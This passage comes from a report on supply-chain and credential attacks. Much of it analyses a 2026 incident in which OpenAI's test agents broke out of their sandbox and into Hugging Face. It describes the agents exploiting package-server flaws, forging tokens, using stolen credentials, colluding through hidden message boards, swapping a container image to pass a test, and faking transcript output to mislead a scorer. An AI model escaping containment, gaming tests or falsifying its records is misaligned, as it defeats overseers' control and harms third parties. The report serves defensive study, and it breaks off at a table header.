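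A worm can use a valid token within seconds of finding it, so making tokens expire after seven or 90 days would not stop it. The limits mainly reduce the number of forgotten tokens that still work on old machines. Requiring a person's approval has more effect. Since May 2026, maintainers have been able to turn on staged publishing, which makes npm hold a new version until someone approves it with a second proof. In *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), GitHub expects that from around January 2027, tokens that skip the second proof will only be able to stage a version, which a person will then have to release.

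GitHub also scans every new version on npm for malware, and it acknowledges that hundreds of new packages a day contain malicious code. A person reviews each detection before npm acts, because developers publish over 30,000 packages a day and a false-alarm rate of 1% would interrupt about 300 legitimate releases. This review gives a fast worm some time to spread.

### Publishing through workload identity

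Trusted publishing applies workload identity to package releases. A GitHub job presents its signed identity token to npm, just as it would to Amazon to get temporary credentials, and npm lets it publish if the repository and workflow in the token match the ones the maintainer has chosen.

With trusted publishing, a project has no publishing token to store, so malware on a developer's laptop can't find one. PyPI, the Python repository, introduced the method in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. GitHub had planned to let projects adopt it at their own pace, but after Shai-Hulud it urged them to switch as soon as possible. Nx was among the projects that switched.

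The method also makes some thefts easier to notice. If a package has always come from its project's build service and a new version comes from someone's laptop, an attacker may have published it with a stolen token. A setting in pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, automatically blocks any version published with weaker authentication than earlier ones (pnpm, 2025). It can also block legitimate versions when a project changes its build system, so users can list exceptions.

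### TanStack

In May 2026 attackers got malware through trusted publishing itself. TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries for websites, published through its build service and held no npm token that they could steal. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), which reproduces the project's own advisory, records that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on 11 May, in about six minutes. They did not alter the workflow that published releases. They reached it in three steps:

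1. The attacker opened a pull request, and a job that measured package sizes ran the attacker's code with the project's permissions. Like Nx, TanStack had used the `pull_request_target` setting.
2. That code planted altered files in the cache, a store of downloaded packages that different jobs shared to save time.
3. When the real release workflow later ran, it loaded the altered files. The attacker's code was now running inside a job that could request an identity token. It read the token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm, ignoring the conditions in the workflow.

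The malware looked for npm and GitHub tokens, keys for logging in to other machines, and credentials from cloud metadata services. It also tried to infect every other package the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim. The security company Mandiant searched Grafana's logs and found no evidence that the attackers had altered the code Grafana delivers to users.

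An egress allowlist would have worked better against the TanStack malware than against the Nx script, because the TanStack malware sent stolen data through an encrypted messenger's file-upload service, which few build jobs have any reason to connect to.

### Why verification passed

Each malicious package had a valid provenance statement that correctly named TanStack's repository, the expected workflow and the main branch. A user who checked the signature and compared these names with the expected ones would have found nothing wrong (SLSA, 2026). The attacker did not need to forge a statement because the malicious code ran inside the genuine build.

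The SLSA project disputes some early accounts, including Kurmi (2026), which said that the packages met Build Level 3, SLSA's highest level for builds. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed statement. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache or read the credentials that sign its statement. The SLSA project argues that a service meeting those rules would have prevented the attack, and the three steps support this, since the attacker depended on the shared cache. On GitHub, a project can reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow that its own developers don't control, but it must then trust whoever controls that workflow.

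TanStack's records contained one clear warning. Both workflow runs that published the malware failed, because the project's tests found a problem after the attacker's code had published the packages. SLSA notes that the usual provenance tools don't check whether a run succeeded. An alert for any package published from a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes. Most of the 84 versions might already have been public by then, but fewer people would have installed them.

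Three weeks later, on 1 June, a second attack produced valid provenance in a different way. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added malicious code to several repositories without code review. They then started the build workflows, which obtained identity tokens and published at least 32 infected packages. Together, these packages had about 80,000 downloads a week.

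Level 3 would not have prevented the Red Hat attack. Isolation protects a build from other builds, but the malicious instructions were in the source code that the build was meant to use. SLSA has separate source records for this problem, which show whether a project required review for a change and who approved it. A user who demanded such a record could have refused the Red Hat packages. The TanStack packages might still have passed, because the malware came from the cache and the reviewed source code was clean.

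Building the software a second time on separate machines and comparing the two builds could have exposed the TanStack attack, as it could have at SolarWinds. It would not have exposed the attack at Red Hat, because both builds would have contained the malware.

| Attack | What the attackers took | Control in place | Could it have stopped them? | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | OAuth tokens for customers' accounts | OAuth permissions | Only by giving Drift less access | Logs of the Salesforce queries, although the attackers deleted the query jobs |
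| Nx | An npm publishing token | npm's check of the token | No, since any copy worked | Victims' secrets in public GitHub repositories |
| Shai-Hulud | Maintainers' accounts and tokens | npm's checks of logins and tokens | No, once the worm had a valid token | Infected versions under the maintainers' names |
| TanStack | An identity token from a running build | Trusted publishing and provenance | No, but isolated builds could have | Accurate provenance and two failed workflow runs |
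| Red Hat | An employee's GitHub account | Code review, identity tokens and provenance | Review could have, if nobody could bypass it | Accurate provenance and the malicious changes in the repositories |

### Changes after TanStack

GitHub closed part of the TanStack route in June 2026. It limited the ability of less trusted jobs to change the cache that other jobs use, and it changed a standard component so that jobs with the project's permissions no longer fetch an outsider's code by default. GitHub also announced that version 12 of npm's installer would stop running install scripts unless the user approved them. Installing a package would then no longer be enough to run malware in it, though the malware could still run when someone used the package.

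Maintainers must opt in to the strongest protections. InfoQ (2026) wrote in August that staged and trusted publishing "remain opt-in and unevenly adopted", which is an assessment, not a measured rate. Counting packages with provenance would also overstate the protection, since SLSA acknowledges that few organisations can check provenance for all the software they depend on. SLSA suggests that a trusted party check it and publish a signed summary.

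Some developers want maintainers to sign releases themselves, with keys that the build service never holds. TanStack's attacker could not have produced such a signature from inside a build job, but a maintainer who signed without inspecting the finished package would still have approved the malware. According to InfoQ, npm has declined the idea for a decade because it might deter contributors.

Waiting before installing a new version is easier, and a company can do it without the maintainer's help. GitHub's automatic update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing an ordinary new version but proposes security fixes at once. The same delay on the invoice company's package mirror would have kept out the malicious Nx versions, which disappeared within hours. It would probably have kept out TanStack's too, because the project published its advisory less than five hours after the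 first malicious release. The delay works only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait. An automatic scanner run by the security company StepSecurity detected the TanStack attack, so malware can be found without other companies installing it first.

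## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. No person directed the individual steps, whereas people had planned the thefts from Drift, npm and TanStack. The agents got in through stolen credentials, malicious data files and flawed package software, so the case is relevant to all three of the older controls.

OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August 2026. It was using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be very persistent. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network.

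ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

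### The route out and the route in

A package server downloads software from the internet for machines that don't have direct access. When one agent tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the package server, that let it choose what the server downloaded. Artifactory became a confused deputy because it had legitimate access to the internet and the agents decided how to use that access.

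The agents next took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. They used its container as a base for the rest of the attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that this container had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, the group of machines that runs its services. But the agents could upload datasets that programs inside the cluster, called workers, would open. In the reach graph, an uploaded file therefore created an arrow from the container to the workers. One dataset made a worker disclose its secrets, and a later one made it run code.

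| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches an outside website |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents first run code in the container at Modal |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face worker returns its own secrets |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent's command runs on a worker |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents get administrator access to several clusters |
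| 12 July, 17:28 | Agents bring a private 731-megabyte benchmark file back to OpenAI's environment |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face's record of the attack ends |

These times come from OpenAI, except for the last one and the time of the administrator access, 22:43. Those two come from Hugging Face's account, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

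The agents controlled the workers through a public Hugging Face dataset. A program on each worker checked the dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. An egress allowlist would have done little against this channel, since the workers need to connect to Hugging Face's own service. It could have blocked some of the agents' other channels, such as the more than one hundred single-use addresses they used at a service that records web requests, because a dataset worker has no obvious reason to contact that service.

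### One credential for many workloads

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI had issued it so that agents could install packages, but it also let them write files. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on the Artifactory server. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), by Artifactory's maker JFrog, describes this as an upload credential becoming a shared memory for agents.

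On 26 June agents used the shared credential to gain administrator access by exploiting another previously unknown flaw, in the way Artifactory renewed tokens. The server should have rejected a forged administrator token because its signature was invalid, but it returned a genuine one. The agents then created administrator accounts and installed plug-ins that ran commands on the server.

A separate workload identity for each agent would have let OpenAI shut out one agent without disturbing the others. It might not have prevented the takeover, because the fault lay in how the server checked tokens. The agents needed a valid credential to exploit that fault, but an agent could probably have used its own. Letting the agents read packages but not write files would at least have prevented the early notes.

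The shared credential mattered little by July. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flawed token functions. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents had reached the internet again by a different route. They also started a new message board, this time by creating directories whose names contained the messages. METR found that this required only the permissions needed to install packages.

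The rebuilt server also gave tokens to callers that had not identified themselves, and workload identity can't protect a service that allows this. On 9 July agents obtained anonymous access tokens that lasted a year, although their later attempts to turn these into administrator access failed. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), JFrog warns in its release notes that attackers could chain several of the flaws if a server allows anonymous access. That setting is off by default.

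### Credentials exposed in public

The agents got their first Hugging Face credentials from a public dataset, where one agent found the tokens of 14 users. That agent confirmed that the accounts could write to the site and posted the tokens to the message board. Another agent found a login for an artifact storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, in a public archive of pasted text. Agents used that account to store payloads, stolen credentials and copied data.

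OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents accessed during the attack. According to The Hacker News, the agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read data from the other two.

A token that expired after an hour would very likely have been useless by the time an agent found it in an old dataset, and a key-bound token would have been useless to the agent from the start. But the agents needed the Hugging Face tokens mainly to upload files, which any registered user may do, so an agent that managed to open its own account could have started the attack without a stolen token.

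OpenAI's agents had used other Hugging Face accounts before these. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* carries Reuters' report that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller traced two hijacked accounts to 13 May. The agents had used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to map or test the network, but stressed that there was no evidence of a breach at that point.

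### From one worker to several clusters

The first worker leaked secrets from its environment variables, including keys for Amazon's cloud and a fixed password for an internal database. Once agents could run code on the workers, they found further credentials, each of which gave access to more systems.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) divides the attack inside Hugging Face into twelve steps. In ten, the agents read something that was already there, and in the other two they used what they had read to create new tokens. Delinea sells identity-security products, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation, but Hugging Face's own account supports it.

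| Credential | Where agents got it | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | A worker's environment variables | Read access to an internal database |
| Temporary machine credential | The cloud's metadata service | The identity of the machine the worker ran on |
| Service tokens valid for 24 hours | The cluster, on request | The permissions of a storage program |
| VPN key | A stored object holding 136 keys | 181 device enrolments in the company's private network |
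| Connector credential | The same object | Administrator access to several clusters |
| Token-signing key | The cluster's stored secrets | New valid tokens on demand |

The most damaging weakness was the object that held 136 keys. Anyone who could read one key in it could read them all, so a program that needed only one password could also have joined the company's network. Hugging Face wrote that everything that happened afterwards "descends from it".

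The connector credential had the same fault as the invoice company's finance key. The connector links staff and programs to the clusters, and Hugging Face had given it one credential for all the clusters. Hugging Face had also mistakenly placed that credential in the group with the highest permissions. The agents became administrators of two clusters within one second.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they advanced mainly by using exposed service credentials. It recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials. The evidence is much stronger for least privilege. Agents posted the first worker's secrets to their message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. They used the VPN key within about an hour of reading it, and the connector credential within two hours and twenty minutes. A one-hour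 lifetime might have stopped them from using the connector credential, but agents running code on the workers could have fetched a new one. A connector credential that worked on only one cluster and could only list its services would have been of little use to them however long it lasted.

### The machine credential that fell short

In one case, narrow permissions did stop an agent. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a worker and obtained the temporary credential of the machine hosting it. The cluster accepted the credential as genuine and let the agent read information about that machine and the worker. It denied the agent's requests for wider listings of the cluster and for its stored secrets.

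The agent authenticated successfully but was not authorised to read the secrets. A shorter-lived credential would not have changed the outcome, because a rule limiting what a single machine may read protected the secrets.

Other agents bypassed the same limit. According to Delinea, an agent that held a machine's identity asked the cluster for tokens belonging to a storage program, which had much wider permissions than the worker. Hugging Face had allowed that program to create containers anywhere in the cluster, and no policy blocked containers with full access to the underlying machine. An intruder who takes over a machine's SPIRE helper gains the same kind of access. Limiting the machine's own credential therefore protects the cluster only if the programs that share the machine also have narrow permissions.

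### Signing keys

Agents took signing keys from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. They used a Hugging Face key that signs identity tokens to forge tokens that the company's services accepted as genuine. In Delinea's reading of Hugging Face's account, investigators saw the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets, but OpenAI reported a month later that an agent used one to download the 731-megabyte benchmark file from a user's account.

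At OpenAI, agents ran code on Artifactory on 13 July, stole the key used to sign its tokens and made themselves administrators. Six days later, agents using a different internal model found signing-key material and code for forging tokens that earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone could read. They made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

If this was the key from 13 July, replacing it every day would have made the leftover copy useless. SPIRE has used a 24-hour default for its signing keys. But an agent still running code on the server could have stolen the replacement too. Keeping the key on a separate device or service that signs on request, as Delinea recommends, is a stronger protection. As Red Hat's 2008 break-in showed, an intruder may still get malicious requests signed, but loses that ability once removed from the system.

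Also on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's central store, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. A little over an hour later, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take control of a machine in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Secrets managers keep keys out of scattered configuration files, but an intruder who gets into one can take many keys at once.

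### Data files that disclosed secrets and ran code

Hugging Face's workers read the data that a user uploads and a configuration that describes it. The agents abused both through features most users would never notice.

The file that disclosed the secrets was in HDF5, a scientific data format that allows a file to refer to data stored in another file. The agents' dataset referred to files on the worker, and the worker returned their contents as if they were rows of data, without running any code from the dataset. Hugging Face had an allowlist of web addresses that datasets could refer to. It had blocked the agents' earlier attempts to use remote addresses, but it didn't cover files on the worker's disk.

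In the later attack, the agents put a template in a configuration field that should have held a number. A template is text that software fills in by following instructions embedded in it, and the worker carried out those instructions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the investigation was complete, described both routes as ways to run code. The company's fuller account eleven days later corrected this, saying that the HDF5 file did not run code.

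The flaw that agents exploited in OpenAI's package server, Artifactory, was much closer to the one in pickle. On 13 July, the agents had Artifactory fetch a Ruby package they had prepared. Artifactory rebuilt the objects described in the package before checking that they were safe, which let the agents run code on the server and steal its signing key.

### What safetensors could have changed

Banning pickle and accepting only safetensors models would not have stopped any of these three attacks, because none of the files held model weights. Scanners like those used on pickle files would not have helped much either, since they look for dangerous functions and the HDF5 file named none.

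A dataset format with two properties of safetensors would have closed both routes into Hugging Face. First, every position in a safetensors header refers to a place in the same file, so a file cannot point to the worker's passwords. Second, the positions are whole numbers, and a loader that accepts only whole numbers will reject a template. Requiring such a format would burden users, because the hub would have to turn away or convert their existing datasets in other formats.

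A hub that can't restrict the file formats it accepts can still limit which secrets its workers hold. Delinea proposes measuring the danger of a file-reading flaw by the credentials it could expose. If the worker's environment had held no secrets, the HDF5 file would have exposed mostly source code. Workload identity could have helped, because a SPIRE helper issues identities to running programs. A flaw that only reads files can expose a stored password, but it can't be used to request an identity from the helper. This protection depends on how the identity is delivered. Kubernetes by default places a service token in a file inside each container, where the same kind of flaw could expose it. Once the agents could run code, they could also have requested an identity from the helper.

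### A container image under a trusted name

Starting on 9 July, agents tried to plant software inside OpenAI's testing environment. They targeted a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Artifactory kept copies of the images that the tests used, including one from CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. Agents published their own image in the Organization 1 account. They exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to make it fetch their image and store it under the trusted image's name.

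An agent replaced a container image to try to pass a test. If the container it was supposed to attack had started from the agent's image, the agent would already have controlled it. OpenAI confirmed that the agent had replaced the image, but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the false one.

A digest check could have made the substitution harmless. A digest is a hash of an image's contents. Requesting an image by digest rather than by name gives the machine a hash to compare, and it will not start an image that does not match. The machine must get the digest from somewhere other than Artifactory, because looking up the image's name there would return the digest of the false image.

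A signature check would also have worked if the machine accepted only CyberGym's signature. If it accepted any valid signature, the agents could have signed the image themselves. METR found that agents wanted to replace their targets with versions that were easier to exploit. Even with only CyberGym's signature accepted, they might have used an older CyberGym image with a known flaw, because its signature would still be valid. A digest would exclude that image, and so would The Update Framework's version numbers.

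The check has to run on the machine that starts the container. By 13 July the agents were administrators of Artifactory and could probably have turned off any check the server made. OpenAI writes that a newly started target could have fetched the false image and run it automatically. This implies neither check was in place for that image, although OpenAI does not say so directly.

The intrusion did not alter Hugging Face's own software. Agents gained permission to change its source code, opened a draft change and triggered an automatic build job, but nobody merged the change. Hugging Face later confirmed that its published images and packages matched the expected digests. That check rules out replaced files, but it would not have revealed malicious source code that went through a normal build, as happened with the Red Hat packages six weeks earlier.

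### Extent

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers and gained full control of at least one machine that hosted those workers. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system.

OpenAI writes that the agents went from running code in one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The connector credential gave them administrator access 6 hours and 36 minutes after the first command that OpenAI has confirmed, which ran at 16:07 on 11 July. Delinea, however, reports that an agent read a token inside a worker at 10:10 that morning, which would make the interval about twelve and a half hours. Both figures fit OpenAI's statement, so the starting point remains uncertain.

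The companies also give different counts of the clusters the agents reached. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one connected cluster, used mostly to list what it contained, and a container in another cluster with full access to its host machine. Hugging Face says the connector credential had the same permissions on almost every cluster, and that the agents reached most of them. OpenAI may be counting only the access it can confirm from its own records.

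The harm to customers was small by comparison. According to Hugging Face, the agents read some records of search queries and five customer datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to the two benchmarks. The company found no changes to public models or datasets. The access controls did little to limit the harm, and an intruder with the same access and a different aim could have done far more damage. Delinea notes that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud provider, they used a test mode that does not execute the command.

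Hugging Face had the agents' commands but not their reasoning, and inferred that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning, and found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answers but believed that the scorer would reject them. METR had better evidence of the agents' aim, but it acknowledges that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and that such agents are often unreliable.

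### Other intrusions in 2026

Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. This also happened during cybersecurity tests, which had been misconfigured. Delinea reports that the models used techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords. Meta has also said that its models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

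The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic share two failures. First, tests that were supposed to stay within a closed environment could reach real systems. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws to get out, while at Anthropic a configuration mistake was enough. Second, the agents got further by using credentials that a patient person could have found or guessed. Better sandboxes would address the first failure. Responsibility for the second lies with the organisations that the agents reached, which had no part in the tests and no way of knowing they were under way.

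## Reconstructing what an agent did

On 16 July 2026, three days after shutting the intruders out, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. It had a record of more than 17,000 of their actions and could trace which credentials they had touched. It did not know which model the agents ran on or who had started them, and learned both from OpenAI four days later.

To account for an action, a record must include which agent acted, what it did, to which system, for whom and under which permission. Hugging Face could say what the agents had done and where. Establishing which agent acted, for whom and under which permission also requires evidence of identity and permission, and a log that the agent can't change.

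### One complete log entry

An agent has several identities at once. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running workload and the authority delegated to it. Each leaves different evidence. A hash of the weights identifies the model, and a hash of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent) identifies the configuration. One configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once, and only a workload identity distinguishes them.

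Suppose the invoice agent drafts an entry for Northgate Paper's $1,840 invoice while working for Priya. A complete log entry could look like this:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | Logger |
| Time | 2 March 2026, 10:01:22 UTC | Ledger's clock |
| Program | `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent` | Workload identity |
| Certificate serial number | `7c1e…` | Workload identity |
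| User | `priya` | Delegated token |
| Permission | `drafts:create` at `ledger`, until 10:05 | Delegated token |
| Model | Weights with hash `91d0…` | File hash |
| Instructions | System prompt with hash `b8a4…` | File hash |
| Software | Image with hash `e47b…`, built from source version `5a2f…` | File hash and provenance statement |
| Input | Email with hash `c03a…` | File hash |
| Operation | `create_draft(supplier="Northgate Paper", amount=1840)` | Ledger |
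| Decision | Allowed by version 12 of the drafts rule | Authorisation policy |
| Result | Draft 20713 created | Ledger |
| Previous entry's hash | `2b96…` | Logger |

The ledger can't detect which model, system prompt or software image an agent is using. The platform that starts the agent has to hash them beforehand and record the hashes under the certificate's serial number, so that an investigator can match them to the ledger's entries. The mail system can hash and record the email in the same way. If the ledger accepted these hashes from the agent, an agent under an attacker's control could send the hashes of the approved files.

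A hash shows only which file the platform started. The provenance statement links that file to a version of the source code, which an investigator can then read. That source code can be clean even when the file is malicious, as with TanStack's malicious packages, which carried accurate provenance statements.

The investigator needs the email itself to find a hidden paragraph that made the agent enter the wrong amount. The hash confirms that the stored copy is the one the agent read.

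If the invoice agent had passed the job to a sub-agent, the entry would need the names of both. No standard for verifying such delegation chains has been deployed, which Otsuka and colleagues call the central accountability gap. Until there is one, the company has to record each token exchange itself and join the records later.

### Hash-chained logs

An intruder who can edit the log can make it name somebody else. A hash-chained log makes such edits detectable. The logger computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it:

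hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data.

If an intruder changes $1,840 to $4,810 in entry 48,213, the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 48,214. The intruder can hide this by recomputing every later hash, which takes a computer well under a second for a few thousand entries. The company therefore has to copy the newest hash regularly to a system that the intruder can't write to. If the ledger logs 600 entries an hour and the company copies the hash every five minutes, the intruder can alter at most the newest 50 or so entries without detection.

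The copies also expose a shortened log. Deleting the last 100 entries leaves a valid chain, but the chain then ends before the last copied hash.

Rekor's tree of hashes lets a client check one entry without the others. With a hash chain, the client has to recompute the hash of every entry since the last trusted one, which is little work for one company's ledger.

A chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. When Kodathala's agents used a built-in tool instead of the gateway, the gateway's log could have been intact and still contained no record of the action. A chain also can't detect a false entry from a logger that an intruder already controls, and it protects that entry from later changes just as it would a true one.

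A second log, kept by a different system, helps with both problems and gives an estimate of what is missing. Suppose the credential proxy logged 900 calls to the ledger last month, the ledger logged 950, and 855 appear in both. The proxy caught 855 of the ledger's 950 calls, or 90%. If the two systems lose entries independently, the proxy's 900 calls are therefore about 90% of the true total N:

N ≈ (900 × 950) / 855 = 1,000.

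The two logs together hold 995 different calls, so about five are missing from both. This estimate would be far too low if an intruder had switched off logging on both machines for an hour.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a strong motive to change their transcripts, which recorded their commands, the output of those commands and their reasoning. According to METR, they believed the automatic scorer would read the transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed clear interest in tampering.

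Some agents falsified their transcripts on a small scale. They broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carries out tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found at least 96 transcripts with such false output, about 7% of its set. All were obvious experiments, and the transcripts still showed how the agents had prepared them.

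OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR says that agents altered output in the transcripts it received. The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a record after the system wrote it. An investigator can still be misled by a transcript that accurately stores false output.

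Agents also found that they could edit or delete logs inside their own containers, though they correctly concluded that these weren't the authoritative copies. Some tried to trigger container resets, which wipe recent activity from a transcript. METR saw no sign that any succeeded, but ordinary resets had already left small gaps in many transcripts.

The record of the agents' message board was more exposed to tampering because it was stored on the package server. Agents twice gained administrator access to that server in the week before OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages significantly but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had linked the entries in a hash chain and regularly copied the newest hash to another system, investigators could have checked whether earlier entries had been changed.

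For the invoice company, this means the ledger should write the entry, and the agent should have no credential for the machine that stores it. That machine should accept new entries but not changes to existing ones. The company should also store the machine's keys separately from its other secrets, which OpenAI did not do with its monitoring credentials.

### What Hugging Face recovered

Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from a container at Modal that the agents controlled and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container while fighting the intrusion. According to the company's timeline, which Schneier quotes, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

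The investigators matched the container's logs to commands and to answers that the agents had submitted to the evaluation. They then compared these records with Hugging Face's logs from its dataset workers and API. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads and split them into pieces, and the investigators used GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model, to decipher most of them.

Comparing the two logs gives a more reliable result than using either alone. If the container's log had a false entry for a command run on a worker, the worker's log should have had no matching entry. For commands that ran only inside the container, investigators have mainly the agents' own log, plus whatever OpenAI recorded.

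Because the recovered logs are incomplete, 17,600 is a minimum. For the same reason, Hugging Face's statement that the agents read only five customer datasets is partly an inference, although its own platform logs support it.

The agents had full control of the container and could probably have deleted the logs. Hugging Face was lucky that they didn't, and a company can't rely on an intruder to leave logs intact.

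Even good records leave disagreements about timing. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face had to correct its statement of how long the attack lasted. The recovered campaign ran for about four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. Dubach also puts the first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI says agents first ran code in the Modal container at 08:30 that day, and it dates their first confirmed full control to 11:34.

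If both companies mean the same container, OpenAI's record is probably missing the first few hours. The earlier time is plausible because OpenAI's table shows that at 03:32 an agent shared working instructions for attacking that container.

### How OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Date | What people found | What followed |
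|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the package server failed, an alert led responders to an unauthorised user and plug-ins that could run commands | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
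| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping ExploitGym tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service | Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them |

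The match on 20 July showed that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face said it had also found OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its own evidence. Willison (2026), drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that the discovery was indirect, since OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only to get the credentials cancelled.

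On 27 June, responders correctly linked the scan to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the package server as a message board. The test continued because of a decision about what that evidence meant, so better logs would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI writes that even after the July outage, the message board's importance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

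Between 16 and 20 July, the problem was that neither company could see the other's records. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's package server, but an internal machine name may mean little to an outsider. Workload identity would not have helped Hugging Face identify the agent, since an intruder using a stolen credential has no reason to present its own identity. An agent's true identity has to come from a record made at a point the agent can't avoid, such as the only exit from its network, which at OpenAI was the package server.

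### Shared credentials and forged tokens

When OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential, the package server's log recorded the credential but not which agent was using it. An anonymous token from the rebuilt server provided even less information.

METR had to work out which agent had written each message by finding the action that wrote it in the agents' transcripts. The agents signed many messages, but with names they had chosen themselves. METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on its third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

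At Hugging Face, a log of requests made with the 14 users' exposed tokens would list people who had nothing to do with the attack. Because the agents shared those tokens, any of hundreds of agents could have made a given request. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", whereas METR counted about 700 participants. The company may have described them as one agent because they shared tokens and a container, though neither account says so.

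Agents also sent some requests through other people's services. In one case, an agent used a web-testing service to build a page containing a small program, then had a screenshot service open it. The screenshot service's browser ran the program, which fetched data from Hugging Face, and the agent read the data from the screenshot. Hugging Face's log would probably have recorded the screenshot service's address.

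Forged tokens can make a log more seriously misleading, because the signature is valid and the log records whatever name the forger chose. The agents forged a token to download the 731-megabyte benchmark file, and Hugging Face's log might show that download as an ordinary authorised read. The company would probably need to check its records of issued tokens to detect the forgery. OpenAI could report the download because it had a record of the agents' side of the exchange.

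### How well the reconstruction methods worked

METR tested parts of its own reconstruction, which combined the agents' messages with their transcripts:

| Question | Test | Result |
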